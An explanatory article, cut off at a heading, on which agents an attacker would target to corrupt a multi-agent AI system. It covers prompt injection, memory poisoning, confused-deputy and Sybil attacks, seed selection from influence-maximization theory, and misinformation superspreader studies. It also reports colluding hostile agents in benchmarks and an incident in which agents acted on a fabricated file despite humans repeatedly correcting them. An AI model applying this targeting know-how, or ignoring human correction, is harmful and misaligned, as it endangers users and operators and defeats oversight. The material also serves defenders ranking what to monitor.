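# Which agents an attacker should compromise to corrupt a multi-agent AI system

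## What does it mean to compromise one agent in a multi-agent system?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages while they work on a task or share a platform. Each agent is a language model that uses tools, keeps notes and writes to other agents. Developers build these systems to divide a large job among specialists or to work on many parts of it at once. Mistakes and lies can also spread through the messages, so an attacker who controls one agent can mislead others that nobody has tampered with. The amount of damage depends on which agent the attacker controls.

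### Agents and their messages

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) gives a working definition: a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks on a user's behalf. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits, an agent looks something up, acts on it, checks the result and tries something else if the first attempt failed.

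*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, requires such a system to have at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another. The participants can all run on the same underlying model, but a single agent that drafts, criticises and revises its own work does not qualify, even though it makes several model calls in a row.

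Agents communicate by direct message, by handing off a task and getting back a result, or through a store they can all read. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* documentation, for example, describes named agents that split a task and coordinate on a shared message board while a verifier checks their work. Many systems also have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others and combines their results. Messages may have fixed fields or be free prose, which is harder to check because a wrong statement can take many plausible forms.

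These systems have grown quickly. By October 2026, a lead agent in Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents could divide a job among up to 1,000 subagents working at once, according to Le Fil IA's *Claude d'Anthropic peut désormais orchestrer jusqu'à 1 000 agents IA en parallèle* (2026), a French summary of reporting by The Decoder. In Anthropic's own tests, a lone agent found at most 27 of 70 bugs hidden in a codebase, while the multi-agent version consistently found 66. The Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand write in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agentic systems also increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

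### The system as a graph

Researchers represent a multi-agent system as a communication graph, or topology. Each agent is a node, and each channel is an edge that points from sender to receiver.

Li, Domico and colleagues (2026) built a small customer-service system for the experiments in *MESA*. It has a customer-facing agent, a database agent, a policy agent, a transaction agent and a supervisor. Each agent has only the records or authority its role requires. The 20 test cases include ordinary returns, expired return windows, membership exceptions and warranty repairs. Each case has a correct decision, approve or deny, and a required follow-up action.

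Suppose a customer wants a refund for a jacket and the return window has closed. The customer-facing agent takes the request, the database agent looks up the purchase date, and the policy agent supplies the rule. The supervisor decides, and the transaction agent moves the money if the answer is yes. The same five agents could be wired together in quite different ways:

| Layout | One way to route the refund request | One-way channels among five agents |
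|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent passes its work to the next: customer-facing, database, policy, supervisor, transaction | 4 |
| Star | The supervisor exchanges messages with each of the other four, which never write to one another | 8 |
| Hierarchy | The supervisor directs the customer-facing and transaction agents; the customer-facing agent directs the database and policy agents | 8 |
| Ring | As in the chain, except that the transaction agent reports back to the customer-facing agent | 5 |
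| Mesh | Every agent can write to every other | 20 |

Working systems use these shapes. Li and colleagues cite Magentic-One, in which a lead agent directs the rest, as a star, and MetaGPT, which writes software, as a chain.

A hub is an agent with many more connections than most, and a leaf is connected to only one other agent. In the star, the supervisor is the hub and the other four agents are leaves. In the ring and the mesh, all positions are equivalent, so there is no hub. Network scientists measure how important a node's position is by its centrality. Degree centrality is the number of links a node has, and betweenness centrality is the share of shortest paths between other nodes that run through it. The supervisor in the star scores highest on both because it is linked to all four other agents and every message between them goes through it.

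An agent's value to an attacker also depends on what it knows and what it is allowed to do, and a graph of which agents can write to which others shows neither. In the chain, the transaction agent comes last, so no path between other agents crosses it and its betweenness is zero. Yet it is the only agent that can pay anyone. Yang and colleagues accordingly treat the placement of authority (permissions, credentials, budgets) as a property separate from topology.

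### How an agent comes to serve an attacker

A compromised agent is one whose messages or actions serve an attacker. The attacker can often compromise an agent by controlling something it reads, and rarely needs to tamper with the underlying model.

In a prompt injection, an attacker places text where an agent will read it, and the agent wrongly treats that text as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum explains that this works because agents lack a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. A user may type the text directly, or an agent may retrieve it from a web page, an email or a tool's output. The customer-facing agent in the refund example is an obvious target because its job is to read what strangers write.

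Poisoned records don't have to contain instructions. If an attacker changes the jacket's purchase date in the database, the database agent will report the false date as if it were correct. An attacker can also poison an agent's own notes, and the agent may keep acting on the false information in later tasks, even after the original source is gone. Poisoning shared memory is worse because several agents use it. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that the damage is then much harder to undo than in a single-agent system.

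An attacker may also alter a message as it passes between two uncompromised agents. Authentication helps because it can verify who sent a message and that nobody changed it in transit, but it cannot verify that the message is true or that the sender has not been compromised.

Finally, an agent may be hostile from the start. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 300 attack cases against four-agent systems, simulates this by adding hostile directions to an agent's standing instructions before the work begins. In some cases a single agent produces wrong or nonsensical output, and in others several agents collude. Where agents from different organisations interact, an attacker may bring its own. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Australian AI Safety Institute, 2026) describes the Sybil attack, in which one agent poses as many separate parties to fake agreement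 among them.

Wherever false material enters the system, honest agents then do most of the spreading, because they summarise it, build on it and send it on. Some injections also copy themselves from agent to agent. The Australian AI Safety Institute recounts an accident that shows how little false material is needed. In a public experiment with a shared file system, one agent invented a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that a real list had existed and had become corrupted, and they dropped their other work to recover it, although humans told them repeatedly that there had never been a list. This happened without an attacker, and an attacker would also have chosen where to put the file.

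### What the attacker wants

The survey by Yang and colleagues sorts system-level harms into seven categories, including leaks of private data and loss of service. Four aims an attacker might have are enough to show why no single agent is always the best target.

If the attacker wants a wrong final answer, such as an approval for the late jacket, the agent to corrupt is one that supplies a deciding fact the others cannot check. In Li and colleagues' example, an altered message from the database agent turns a correct denial into an approval. In a star, the database agent is a leaf, so ranking agents by number of links would put it level with three others. Corrupting the supervisor would also work, because the supervisor makes the decision.

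If the attacker instead wants an unauthorized action, here moving the money whatever the supervisor concludes, the natural target is the transaction agent or any agent whose requests it carries out without checking. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its powers. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a case similar to the refund example, in which a company adds an outside scheduling component to its customer-support agent and gives the component broad access. An attacker who compromises this minor component can call account-management functions and then move to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

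A false consensus requires many agents to adopt the same false belief or convention. No single agent decides the outcome, so a compromised agent's influence depends on how many others hear from it and whether it ever changes its position. Agents that always promote one option and never change their minds are called a committed minority. Well-connected agents are better targets for this kind of attack. In the six-agent networks of *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), an attacker at the hub succeeded in 65% of trials on average, compared with 24% for an attacker at a leaf. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) likewise identifies hubs as the most efficient targets for overturning an established convention.

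The last aim is the widest spread. The attacker wants to reach as many agents as possible and may not care what any one of them decides. The agents where a spread begins are its seeds, and together they form the seed set. The reproduction number is the average number of new agents that each infected agent infects. A spread tends to grow when this number is above one and die out when it is below. An agent with many contacts makes a good seed only if its contacts pass the material on. The transaction agent is valuable to a thief but could be a poor seed, because material that reaches it will spread no further if it receives orders and sends nothing back.

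A supervisor at the centre of a star is a strong choice for all four aims. The best target is less obvious when other agents hold the deciding facts and the payment rights, when the layout has no centre, or when the attacker cannot reach the supervisor.

### Criticality, exposure and attack success rate

That last condition requires distinguishing criticality from exposure. Criticality is how much harm follows if an agent or channel is corrupted, including the harm that other agents do downstream. Exposure is how easily an attacker can reach that agent or channel. Li and colleagues make this distinction for channels, and it applies equally to agents. The customer-facing agent is highly exposed because anyone with a complaint can write to it. The database agent may be more critical, but an outsider who cannot alter the company's records has no direct way to corrupt it.

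An agent's exposure depends on the attacker, just as its criticality depends on the attacker's aim. Yang and colleagues distinguish attackers who control outside content, ordinary users, attackers who control a participating agent, and those who control shared infrastructure such as the message router. An attacker who controls the router can reach every channel that runs through it, while an ordinary user starts with one. A study that lets its attacker corrupt any agent therefore measures only criticality, and the agent it finds most damaging may be one that few real attackers could reach.

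Experimenters usually report their results as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack had its intended effect, but they define that effect differently. Li and colleagues consider only the tasks that a system gets right without interference, and measure the fraction that go wrong under attack. If a system handles 16 of 20 refund cases correctly and an attack spoils 4 of the 16, the rate is 25%. For direct prompt injections, Kavathekar and colleagues count a success whenever an agent calls the malicious tool named in the injected text. A rate of 40% in one study and 20% in another may therefore be no guide to which system is safer. Comparisons between attacker positions within one study are much more reliable, because the definition of success stays the same.

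### Why a defender needs a ranking

A defender would ideally inspect every message. That means watching 8 channels in the five-agent star and 20 in the mesh. A lead agent with 1,000 subagents has 2,000 channels even if the subagents never write to one another, and a full mesh of 1,000 agents has 999,000. Each automatic check takes computing time and delays the work, and false alarms block legitimate messages. Even without these checks, multi-agent systems usually use 3 to 10 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as a single agent needs for an equivalent task, according to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*. Human review scales even less well, and the Frontier Model Forum considers it impractical to review outputs one by one when agents run in parallel and influence each other.

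So defenders have to choose where to look, and choosing carefully matters only if the harm is concentrated in a few places. When Li and colleagues corrupted one channel at a time in the customer-service system, the most damaging fifth of the channels accounted for more than half of all successful attacks.

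## What does influence maximization theory say about choosing starting points?

Li and colleagues' system had only five agents, so they could find the most damaging channels by corrupting them one at a time. Choosing several starting points in a large network is harder, because two that work well separately may add little to each other if they mislead the same agents. Researchers have studied this problem, called influence maximization, since 2001, mostly in networks of customers or villagers.

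Influence maximization began as a marketing problem. In *Mining the Network Value of Customers*, Domingos and Richardson (2001) argued that a company wastes money when it judges each customer in isolation. A customer who buys little may deserve a free sample if her friends follow her advice, and a keen customer doesn't need one if her friends would have persuaded her anyway. The paper defines a customer's network value as the expected profit from everyone she influences, directly or through others, and estimates it from 2.8 million film ratings by 72,916 users of a recommendation site. This value depends on whom else the company has already approached, so the company cannot score everyone once and pick the highest scorers.

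*Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) defined the problem in the form that most later work uses. Given a network, a rule for how something spreads through it, and a number k, the task is to choose the k starting points, called seeds, that maximize the expected number of people reached.

### Two models of spread

Kempe and colleagues worked with two rules. In the independent cascade model, every link has a probability, and the spread runs in rounds:

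1. The seeds start out active, which can mean informed, convinced or infected. Everyone else is inactive.
2. Each person who has just become active gets a single chance to activate each inactive neighbour, and succeeds with the probability on that link.
3. Everyone who became active in this round gets the same single chance in the next one. Nobody repeats a failed attempt.
4. The process stops when a round produces no newly active people.

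In the linear threshold model, people respond to accumulated pressure from their neighbours. Each of a person's neighbours has a weight, and these weights add up to at most 1. Before the spread begins, each person gets a random threshold between 0 and 1. A person becomes active once the total weight of their active neighbours reaches that threshold. For example, a person with a threshold of 0.6 and four neighbours of weight 0.25 becomes active once three of those neighbours are active. The thresholds are random because whoever chooses the starting points does not know how stubborn each person is.

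Suppose a village health campaign can train two of three candidates to pass on advice about a vaccine. Candidate A can tell listeners 1 to 4, B can tell listeners 1 to 3, and C can tell listeners 5 and 6. Each conversation succeeds with probability 0.5, and the listeners tell nobody else.

A and B have the most contacts. Persons 1, 2 and 3 are contacts of both, so each learns the advice with probability 0.75, missing it only if both conversations fail. Person 4 is a contact of only one and learns it with probability 0.5. Counting the two seeds, A and B reach 2 + 3 × 0.75 + 0.5 = 4.75 people on average. A and C share no contacts, so each of their six contacts learns the advice with probability 0.5, and the pair reaches 2 + 6 × 0.5 = 5.0 people on average. Although C is the worst single choice, it is a better partner for A than B is, because B's contacts overlap with A's.

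### Why the best set is hard to find, and why a simple method does well

Anyone can check all three pairs in this village by hand, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten seeds from 1,000 villagers. Some problems with this many options have shortcuts, but Kempe and colleagues proved that influence maximization is NP-hard in both models. A method that always found the best set quickly would also solve a huge family of other problems with no known fast method.

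Their proof for the independent cascade uses one member of that family, Set Cover. Suppose each health worker has a fixed list of people and every conversation succeeds. Then k workers can reach the whole village only if their lists together include everyone, and deciding whether k such lists exist is the Set Cover problem. A method that always found the best seeds quickly would therefore also solve Set Cover quickly.

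A planner can still get close to the best set, because of a property called submodularity, or diminishing returns: a new seed never adds more to a large set than it would have added to a smaller set contained in it. Writing σ(S) for the expected number of people that seed set S reaches, the condition is that

σ(S ∪ {v}) − σ(S) ≥ σ(T ∪ {v}) − σ(T)

whenever T contains everyone in S. In the village, B reaches 2.5 people on its own but adds only 1.75 once A is a seed.

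To prove this for every independent cascade, Kempe and colleagues decided at random, before the cascade starts, whether each link is live (an attempt to spread along it would succeed) or blocked. Deciding this in advance doesn't change the probability of any outcome. A person ends up active exactly when a path of live links leads to them from some seed. *Theories for influencer identification in complex networks* (2017) points out that physicists study the same model as percolation. Once the live links are fixed, a new seed adds only the people it can reach whom no other seed already reaches, and that number never increases as the set of seeds grows. Averaging over all possible combinations of live and blocked links preserves this property. The linear threshold model has an equivalent description in which each person has at most one live incoming link.

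Diminishing returns make a greedy method reliable. The planner picks the single best seed, then keeps adding whichever seed most increases the total reach until the budget runs out. In the village, the planner picks A, which reaches 3.0 people alone, and then C, which adds 2.0.

Kempe and colleagues took the guarantee from an older theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher. At each step, there is a gap between the spread of the greedy set so far and the spread of the best k seeds. Adding all k of the best seeds would close this gap. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each one alone sum to at least the whole gap, so at least one of them would close at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice does at least as well, so each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is never more than 1/e, or about 37%. The greedy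 set therefore reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible spread. Nobody has a fast exact formula for the spread, so Kempe and colleagues estimated it by running 10,000 simulations for each candidate set, which weakens the guarantee slightly.

The greedy method can miss the best choice. Suppose the planner picks two starting people and every conversation succeeds. X can tell persons 1 to 4, Y can tell 1, 2 and 5, and Z can tell 3, 4 and 6. The greedy planner picks X first and ends up with 7 informed people, counting the starters, while picking Y and Z would give 8.

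The guarantee also holds when the planner weights people by importance and maximizes the total weight reached, so it covers more of the attacker's aims from the refund example. An attacker who only wants to reach as many agents as possible would weight them equally, while a thief would put nearly all the weight on the transaction agent.

### When rankings by position mislead

In practice, many planners skip the search and choose the nodes that rank highest on a measure of centrality. Common measures include degree, which counts a node's links, and betweenness, which measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. Another is closeness, which ranks nodes by their average distance in steps to every other node, from shortest to longest.

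Kempe and colleagues compared greedy selection with two of these rankings on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by coauthorship. In the linear threshold model, the greedy seeds reached about 18% more people than the seeds with the highest degree and over 40% more than those with the highest closeness. Many of the best-connected physicists worked with one another, so targeting all of them was redundant, as it was with A and B in the village.

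The rankings did even worse when influence spread easily. With a 10% chance of transmission for each joint paper, a well-chosen first seed activated almost a quarter of the network, probably including the other hubs, so adding those hubs as seeds achieved almost nothing. Random seeds beat both rankings once the budget exceeded 12 seeds, because some of them were in parts of the network that the first hub hadn't reached.

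Betweenness and closeness can also mislead about a single seed. Suppose there are two hamlets of five people each, in which everyone knows everyone else in their own hamlet, and a courier who knows one person in each. The courier ranks first on both measures, because all 25 pairs of people from different hamlets are connected only through him and he is on average 1.8 steps from everyone else. But he has only two contacts, while most villagers have four. If each conversation succeeds one time in ten, a spread that starts with the courier reaches 1.3 people on average, counting him, and one that starts with an ordinary villager reaches 1.5. A message that starts in one hamlet can reach the other only through the courier, so he is a better candidate for vaccination than for seeding.

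Degree gives the right answer in this case, but it weights every link equally, regardless of how much passes along it, and ignores overlap in what the chosen nodes reach. All three measures score nodes individually, but the planner needs a set of nodes that works well together.

### When one source is not enough

In an independent cascade, one successful conversation is enough to convert someone. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) argues that many behaviours do not spread this way. It defines a complex contagion as one that requires contact with two or more active sources, so repeated contact with the same source does not count. A cold that passes with probability 0.2 at each meeting has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of passing over ten meetings with one sick colleague. Someone who wants two independent opinions, however, is still unconvinced after ten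 conversations with the same friend.

Centola and Macy gave four reasons why people might wait for a second source. Joining a strike is less risky when others have joined. A surprising story is more credible from several tellers, and an unusual choice seems more legitimate once friends have made it. Excitement also builds in crowds. *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) reported a field trial with farmers in 200 Malawian villages, and the results were consistent with people waiting for a second source.

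The change reverses the advice in the village example. Suppose each conversation still succeeds with probability 0.5, but a listener accepts the vaccine only after successful conversations with two different people:

| Seeds | People reached if one source is enough | People reached if two sources are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| B alone | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| C alone | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| A and B | 4.75 | 2.75 |
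| A and C | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Persons 1 to 3 each have a one-in-four chance of hearing from both A and B, and nobody can hear from both A and C. B is now the only useful partner for A because of the same overlap that made it a poor one before. Diminishing returns also fail, since B reaches only itself when it is alone but adds 1.75 people on average after A. A greedy planner has no reason to prefer any of the three candidates as the first seed because they all have the same score.

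According to *On the Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks*, if each additional active neighbour affects a person less than the one before, then adding starting points has diminishing returns on average across the whole network. The linear threshold model meets this condition because its thresholds are random. Kempe and colleagues proved that if everyone instead has a fixed threshold, such as half of their neighbours, no fast method can guarantee any useful fraction of the best spread unless P = NP.

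Centola and Macy studied contagion on a ring of people, each linked to the two nearest on either side. A simple contagion needs only one link to jump to a distant part of the ring. If adoption takes two sources, the jump needs three links: two to convince the first person there, and a third to help that person convince a second. In general, a threshold of a sources needs a(a + 1)/2 links. When Centola and Macy simulated high thresholds, they therefore started each spread with a person and all of that person's neighbours. Such a cluster can convince people just outside it who have several contacts inside. Scattered hubs cannot do this if each of their neighbours has only one active contact, however many neighbours the hubs have.

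Hubs are also less effective seeds in networks where links are concentrated on them. *The Influence “Paradox”* (Hsiao and Christakis, 2026) simulated networks of 100 people with seven contacts on average. People adopted a behaviour once 15% of their contacts had done so, so someone with seven contacts needed two of them to adopt first. The seeds were the ten best-connected people. Where links were random, everyone eventually adopted. Where links were concentrated on a few hubs, adoption stopped at just over 50%. Data from a health trial in Honduran villages showed a similar pattern for the less widely adopted of two practices. This is probably because people around a large hub have few links to one another, so they cannot provide each other with a second contact who has adopted. The result compares one seeding rule across two kinds of network, so it does not imply that the least connected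 people would have been better seeds.

Researchers disagree about how often clustering helps. Centola and Macy found that it did in their main simulations, which used strict thresholds, and got similar results when they added some randomness. But *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) found that links to distant parts of a network speed the spread when people occasionally adopt without enough reinforcement.

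*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) examines cases between the two positions. In its model, people adopt a behaviour with a low probability at each contact until they have met a set number of active neighbours, and with a higher probability afterwards. Random links reach more new people but provide less reinforcement than clustered links. In most cases, random networks spread the behaviour at least as far as clustered ones. Even under the conditions most favourable to clustering, clustered networks outperformed random ones by a margin of 5% in only 22% of the combinations tested. The advantage of clustering shrank further when people stayed influential for longer or had more neighbours.

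This weakens the claim that complex contagions generally need clustered networks. It is weaker evidence about where to put the seeds, because Wan and colleagues started every spread from a cluster in both kinds of network. Clustered seeds have their clearest advantage when a single source almost never convinces anyone. Whether AI agents behave like that has to be tested, and researchers have begun to fit opinion models to them.

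### A few more seeds chosen at random

Choosing seeds well requires a map of the network, which can be expensive to make. A 2018 draft of *Just a Few Seeds More* (Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, 2018) cites an estimate that surveying the social networks of 120 Indian villages would cost about $190,000 and take over eight months. The paper measures the value of such a map by how many extra seeds random selection would need to match the best possible choice. The published version (Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, 2025) finds that in the independent cascade model, either a few extra random seeds are enough or even the best seeds do not spread the message far.

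The draft gives the example of a large star network, in which many people are each connected only to one person at the centre. Each conversation passes the message on half the time, so seeding the centre informs about half the network. A single random seed is almost certainly at the edge and informs the centre only half the time, so the expected spread is about a quarter of the network. With six random seeds, the chance that at least one informs the centre is 63 in 64, and the expected spread is over 98% of the best possible. A hub has so many contacts that a planner who knows nothing about the network is likely to seed some of them.

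In a network where links form at random, the theorems require each informed person to inform more than one other on average (a reproduction number above one). Below that level, the share of people reached shrinks towards zero as the network grows, even if the planner knows in advance which conversations will succeed. In networks with very large hubs, the result holds without any such condition on the probability of passing information on. The seeds must also be few compared with the population.

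Strictly, the theorems apply to networks that grow without limit, and the number of additional seeds must grow too, though it can grow arbitrarily slowly. In simulations on a random network of 1,000 people who each inform 1.5 others on average, seven random seeds came within 5% of the five that an all-knowing planner would choose. In simulations on a part of Facebook with nearly 4,000 users and a 5% chance of transmission, ten random seeds did better than eleven chosen by a centrality measure designed for diffusion. *Seeding with Costly Network Information* (2019) notes that the theorems average over many random networks, so they don't guarantee the result for any particular one.

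The time available also matters, because a message takes time to reach the hubs from random seeds. In the Indian village networks, random seeding needed fewer than nine additional seeds when the message had three or more rounds to spread. With only one or two rounds, it needed noticeably more, though still fewer than 15.

The result can fail when people need to hear from several sources before adopting a behavior, because random seeds are rarely next to one another. In simulations of this case, *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017) found that choosing seeds using the network's structure achieved about 80% of the best possible spread, compared with about 50% for random seeding.

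Keeping the communication graph secret may therefore offer a defender little protection where false material spreads easily between agents. An attacker without a map could do nearly as well as one who has it if additional agents are easy to compromise, but this is a demanding condition. An ordinary customer in the refund example can write only to the customer-facing agent, and so cannot choose agents at random. Hubs also still matter. In the star, every random seed relies on the centre to pass the message on, so a centre that refused would stop the spread.

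### What the theory takes as given

All of these results depend on a model of the network, so a planner who uses one to choose seeds needs to know who can influence whom. *Non-robustness of diffusion estimates on networks with measurement error* (2024) shows that a forecast can greatly underestimate how far something will spread even if the share of missing links is close to zero. This is because a single unrecorded link may lead into a region that the map shows as out of reach. The paper also finds that a small mistake about where the spread began changes the outcome a great deal.

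Knowing only part of a network still helps in choosing starting points. *Influence maximization under limited network information* (2022) tested a method that samples some nodes, picks one random neighbour of each, and seeds the best-connected of those neighbours. In simulations, this generally spread influence further than seeding clusters or the best-connected nodes in the original sample.

Influence may also spread through channels outside the network. Rossman and Fisher (2021), in *Network hubs cease to be influential in the presence of low levels of advertising*, found that even a little advertising, which reaches people directly, removes the advantage of starting with hubs. A multi-agent system has similar channels when many agents read the same web page or shared memory, and a graph that records only direct messages would omit them.

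The planner must also know the probabilities. In the village, A and C are the better pair at a probability of 0.5, but at 0.2 A and B are better, reaching 3.28 people on average compared with 3.2 for A and C. Overlap matters little when most conversations fail, so B's additional contact is worth more. The ranking switches at a probability of one third, and a planner whose estimate falls on the wrong side of that value picks the wrong pair even with a perfect map. Kempe and colleagues assigned their physicists simple probabilities, such as 1% or 10% for every joint paper, and did not try to estimate real ones.

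Finally, both cascade models assume that a message does not change as it spreads. Each person is either active or inactive, and the tenth person in a chain passes on exactly what the first did. Language-model agents, however, summarise, combine and reword what they read. The first summary might omit a false purchase date, or an agent might drop the caveats from a doubtful claim, so that the next agent reads it as settled fact. The chance that an agent passes the material on then depends on the wording it received, which a single fixed probability on each link cannot represent.

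## What do studies of human misinformation show about who spreads it?

Influence maximization theory assumes that someone knows who influences whom. Social media gives researchers a partial record of this, because they can see who posted a false story and who reposted it. They keep finding that a tiny fraction of accounts does most of the sharing. These counts alone don't show that an attacker should recruit those accounts or that a platform should ban them.

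Sharing the most misinformation, causing others to share it and being worth removing are separate properties, and each needs its own kind of evidence. Suppose Ann reposts fifty false stories a day to followers who ignore her, while Ben posts one that a thousand people repost. Ben causes more sharing than Ann, but banning him might still achieve little, because his followers might have picked up the same story from somebody else.

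### A few accounts do most of the sharing

Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched Twitter accounts to US voter records and tracked what those accounts posted. They counted a link as fake news if it led to a site that looks like a news outlet but lacks a newsroom's editorial checks, even if the article itself was accurate. Only 0.1% of the accounts, or about 16 people, made 79.8% of the fake news shares, and 1% of the accounts received 80% of the potential exposures.

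Sixteen people are a small group to generalise from. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, studied a panel about 40 times the size of the earlier one during the 2020 election. They found that 2,107 "supersharers", 0.3% of the panel, made 80% of the fake-news shares. Sharing of other political news was less concentrated, with 11,199 people, about 1.7% of the panel, making 80% of the shares.

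DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, counted how often other people retweeted each account's original posts that linked to any of 738 sites that fact-checkers consider untrustworthy.

| Study | Twitter accounts | Period | What the study counted | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grinberg and colleagues | 16,442 US voters | August to December 2016 | Links to fake-news sites that each account shared | 0.1% of accounts made 79.8% of shares |
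| Baribi-Bartov and colleagues | 664,391 US voters | August to November 2020 | Links to fake-news sites that each account shared | 0.3% of accounts made 80% of shares |
| DeVerna and colleagues | 448,103 users in a 10% sample of public tweets | January to October 2020 | Retweets of each account's own posts linking to low-credibility sites | 10 accounts earned over 34% of retweets from March to October |

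The heavy sharers in the voter studies mainly relayed other people's posts. Retweets made up about three quarters of the average supersharer's posts in 2020. Grinberg and colleagues had suspected that many of the 2016 supersharers used software to post for them, but Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found little sign of this in 2020. They estimated that at most 7.1% of supersharers were bots, and concluded that most of the volume came from people repeatedly retweeting by hand.

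DeVerna and colleagues' superspreaders, by contrast, wrote posts that other people passed on. The study ranked accounts on their behaviour in January and February, then checked how well each ranking predicted which accounts would be retweeted over the next eight months. One ranking added up the retweets of each account's low-credibility posts. Another used the h-index, the largest number h such that an account has h posts with at least h retweets each, so one viral post is not enough for a high score. The top ten accounts on either list later received over 34% of the retweets, close to the 38.1% that a perfect forecast would have captured.

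Follower counts did much worse. The ten accounts with the most followers received almost none of the later retweets. A follower count measures how many people could see an account's posts, but not how often the account links to untrustworthy sites, which many popular accounts seldom do.

### Twelve people and two denominators

The best-known and most disputed claim of this kind comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit. In March 2021 it named twelve people as the source of most anti-vaccine content on social media and called them the Disinformation Dozen. According to The Star's *Most anti-vaccine misinformation on social media linked to 12 individuals* (2021), CCDH attributed 65% of a sample of content to them. People had posted or shared the content in that sample 812,000 times on Facebook and Twitter in about six weeks. For Facebook alone, CCDH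 attributed 73% to the twelve.

That August, Facebook's vice president of content policy replied in *How We're Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders* (Bickert, 2021) that the twelve people accounted for about 0.05% of all views of vaccine-related content on Facebook. She also objected that CCDH had examined only 483 pieces of content from 30 groups, some with as few as 2,500 members, and had not explained how it chose them.

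The two percentages differ by a factor of more than a thousand, mostly because CCDH measured a share of anti-vaccine content and Facebook measured a share of all content about vaccines, which would include news reports and official health advice. Both figures could be correct. If anti-vaccine content made up about 0.07% of all vaccine-related views, or roughly one in 1,500, the twelve could account for 73% of anti-vaccine views and 0.05% of all vaccine-related views. Facebook did not publish the percentage of vaccine-related views that went to anti-vaccine content, which would settle whether the two figures are compatible.

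The numerators differ too. In *Fact-Checking Facebook's Latest Disinformation Campaign*, CCDH's chief executive, Ahmed (2021), explained that CCDH counted an item if it featured one of the twelve or came from one of their websites, even when an ordinary user had posted it. He complained that Facebook left out images and videos that other people had reposted. Facebook also counted views, whereas CCDH counted pieces of content.

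CCDH's figure is reasonable evidence that a few people supplied much of the material in the 30 groups it examined, which Ahmed described as dedicated to spreading vaccine misinformation. It is weak evidence about Facebook as a whole, because those groups are not a representative sample. Facebook's figure shows that the twelve were a small part of the overall conversation about vaccines, which CCDH had not denied. In *The Disinformation Dozen*, Nogara, Vishnuprasad and colleagues (2022) examined the same people on Twitter and described them as primary sources. They also looked for secondary accounts that helped spread their material.

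### Who causes others to share?

Retweet records are a poor measure of the role of those secondary accounts, because Twitter's data credit every retweet to the author of the original post. Suppose an unknown user posts a rumour, a celebrity retweets it, and then a thousand of the celebrity's fans retweet it too. The unknown user gets credit for all 1,001 retweets, although almost none would have happened without the celebrity.

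The records also don't show what people would have done without supersharers. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found that 5.2% of the voters in their panel followed a supersharer, and that these followers received fake news at 2.5 times the average rate. This might be because supersharers exposed them to it, or because people who like such material choose to follow supersharers. The study does not establish how supersharers affect their followers' attitudes and behaviour.

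Simulations can isolate the cause, because the researcher can start the same process from different people. Watts and Dodds (2007) did this in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* to test the old marketing idea that a small group of influential people drives large changes in opinion. They simulated 10,000 people in random networks and defined influentials as the 10% who directly influence the most others. Each simulation starts with one person adopting a new opinion and follows the resulting cascade. Everyone else adopts the opinion once a set fraction of their contacts have adopted it (18% in the main example).

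Whether a large cascade could happen depended mainly on the network. Sparse networks had too few links for an opinion to spread far, and in dense ones a single adopter was too small a fraction of anyone's contacts to convince them. At densities in between, almost anyone could start a large cascade. When people had three contacts on average, influentials had about six, but the cascades they started were barely larger than average.

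People with fewer contacts are easier to convince. If people adopt an opinion once 18% of their contacts hold it, someone with five contacts adopts it after one of them does, because one in five is 20%, while someone with six contacts needs two. The best-connected people are therefore the hardest to convince, and a new opinion starts to spread through people with fewer contacts who influence others like themselves.

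Watts and Dodds also report conditions in which influentials matter more. They simulated networks with a few "hyperinfluentials", the most connected of whom directly influenced 119 people, about 40 times the average. When these networks were barely dense enough for large cascades, the most influential 10% of people started cascades more than ten times the average size, although they had only about six times the average number of direct contacts. But opinions generally spread less well in these unequal networks, because the people who were easy to convince had fewer contacts to pass them on to. In some networks made up of close-knit groups, influentials started smaller cascades than average, because they mostly knew other influentials.

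These results are compatible with the Twitter findings. Watts and Dodds modelled advice between acquaintances and explicitly excluded newspaper columnists, television personalities and bloggers. The superspreaders that DeVerna and colleagues identified included political pundits, media outlets and broadcasters, who speak to large audiences at once. Watts and Dodds's simulations are a reason to doubt that a well-connected acquaintance makes a much better seed than anyone else, but they provide little evidence about someone with a million followers.

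### Aiming at well-connected accounts

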